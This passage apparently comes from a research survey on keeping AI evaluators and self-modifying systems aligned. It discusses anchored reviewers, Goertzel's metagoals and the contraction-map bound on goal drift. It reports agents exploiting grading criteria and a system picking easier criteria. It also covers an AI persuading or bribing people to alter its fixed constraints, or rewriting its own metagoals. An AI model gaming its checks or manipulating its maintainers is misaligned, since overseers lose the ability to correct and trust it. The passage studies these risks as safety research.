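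Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one confines them to what it already measures. In the paper-writing experiment, they tried to go beyond the anchor by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The fixed-evaluator search had produced a reviewer that favoured AI-written papers, while the new reviewer treated them about as strictly as human ones. But its accuracy on new human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced, so it was worse by the anchor alone. The researchers had decided that equal strictness was worth some loss of accuracy, and they could not have made that decision just by comparing the two reviewers. The method also assumes that those AI-written papers deserved rejection, an assumption that will become less safe as AI writers improve.

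*DecoEvo* points out that, without outside evidence, a system that picks grading criteria by its current agent's scores may just pick easier ones. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator to agree with ten reference examples and checked it against others not used in training. When they removed the safeguards based on these examples, the evaluator degenerated until it detected nothing useful. Even with the safeguards, agents learned to exploit the criteria for written reports, and a separate judge had to catch this.

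The right to change the contract can't rest only with the system it governs. Pu and colleagues argue that people must be able to test standards independently of the rule under revision, and to tell authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift. A score can't show which kind of change has occurred. If the controller's operators decide that case 3 no longer belongs in the floor, the new contract may be identical to one a careless or hostile editor would have written, and people could tell the two apart only by checking the record of who approved the change.

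### Metagoals instead of guarantees

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that a fixed part would constrain an advanced system. The system's adaptable parts would find ways around the fixed ones, and the system could persuade or bribe people to change the fixed parts. Goertzel adds that human goals are too ambiguous and changeable for a precise copy of them to be coherent. Overseers don't solve the problem either, since they need suitable motives of their own.

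He proposes building in *metagoals*, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change. One kind aims to keep the main goals stable, and another lets them change at a moderate pace. For stability, he models a round of self-modification as a map $T$ from one probability distribution over the system's states to the next, and wants $T$ to bring any two distributions closer together:

$$d(T(x),T(y))\le c\,d(x,y),\qquad c<1 .$$

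By a standard theorem, repeated modification then leads to a single fixed point, wherever the system starts. This would be an advantage over a margin. If each round also pushes the system off course by up to $\varepsilon$, the effect of each push fades, and a system that starts at the fixed point stays within $\varepsilon/(1-c)$ of it. With $c=0.9$ and a push of 0.2 points per round, that limit is 2 points, whereas a margin of 0.2 points per rewrite allows a loss of 20 points over 100 rewrites.

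However, someone has to show that the system's self-modifications have this property, and Goertzel only sketches why they might. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is a good one, so a system could settle reliably on goals that nobody wants. A moderate pace of change guarantees even less, because small shifts in the goals at each rewrite can add up to a change of any size. In the most flexible version, the metagoal and the measure of gradual change may also evolve, which brings back the problem of an evaluator judging its own replacement.

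Goertzel accepts that his approach is "a bit fuzzy and slippery" and unlikely to provide absolute guarantees, but he hopes it would strongly bias a system towards its makers' general intentions. His objection to fixed parts is serious for any system that can influence the people who maintain them. But it applies to metagoals too, since a system that can get past a protected evaluator through persuasion could presumably also rewrite a metagoal.
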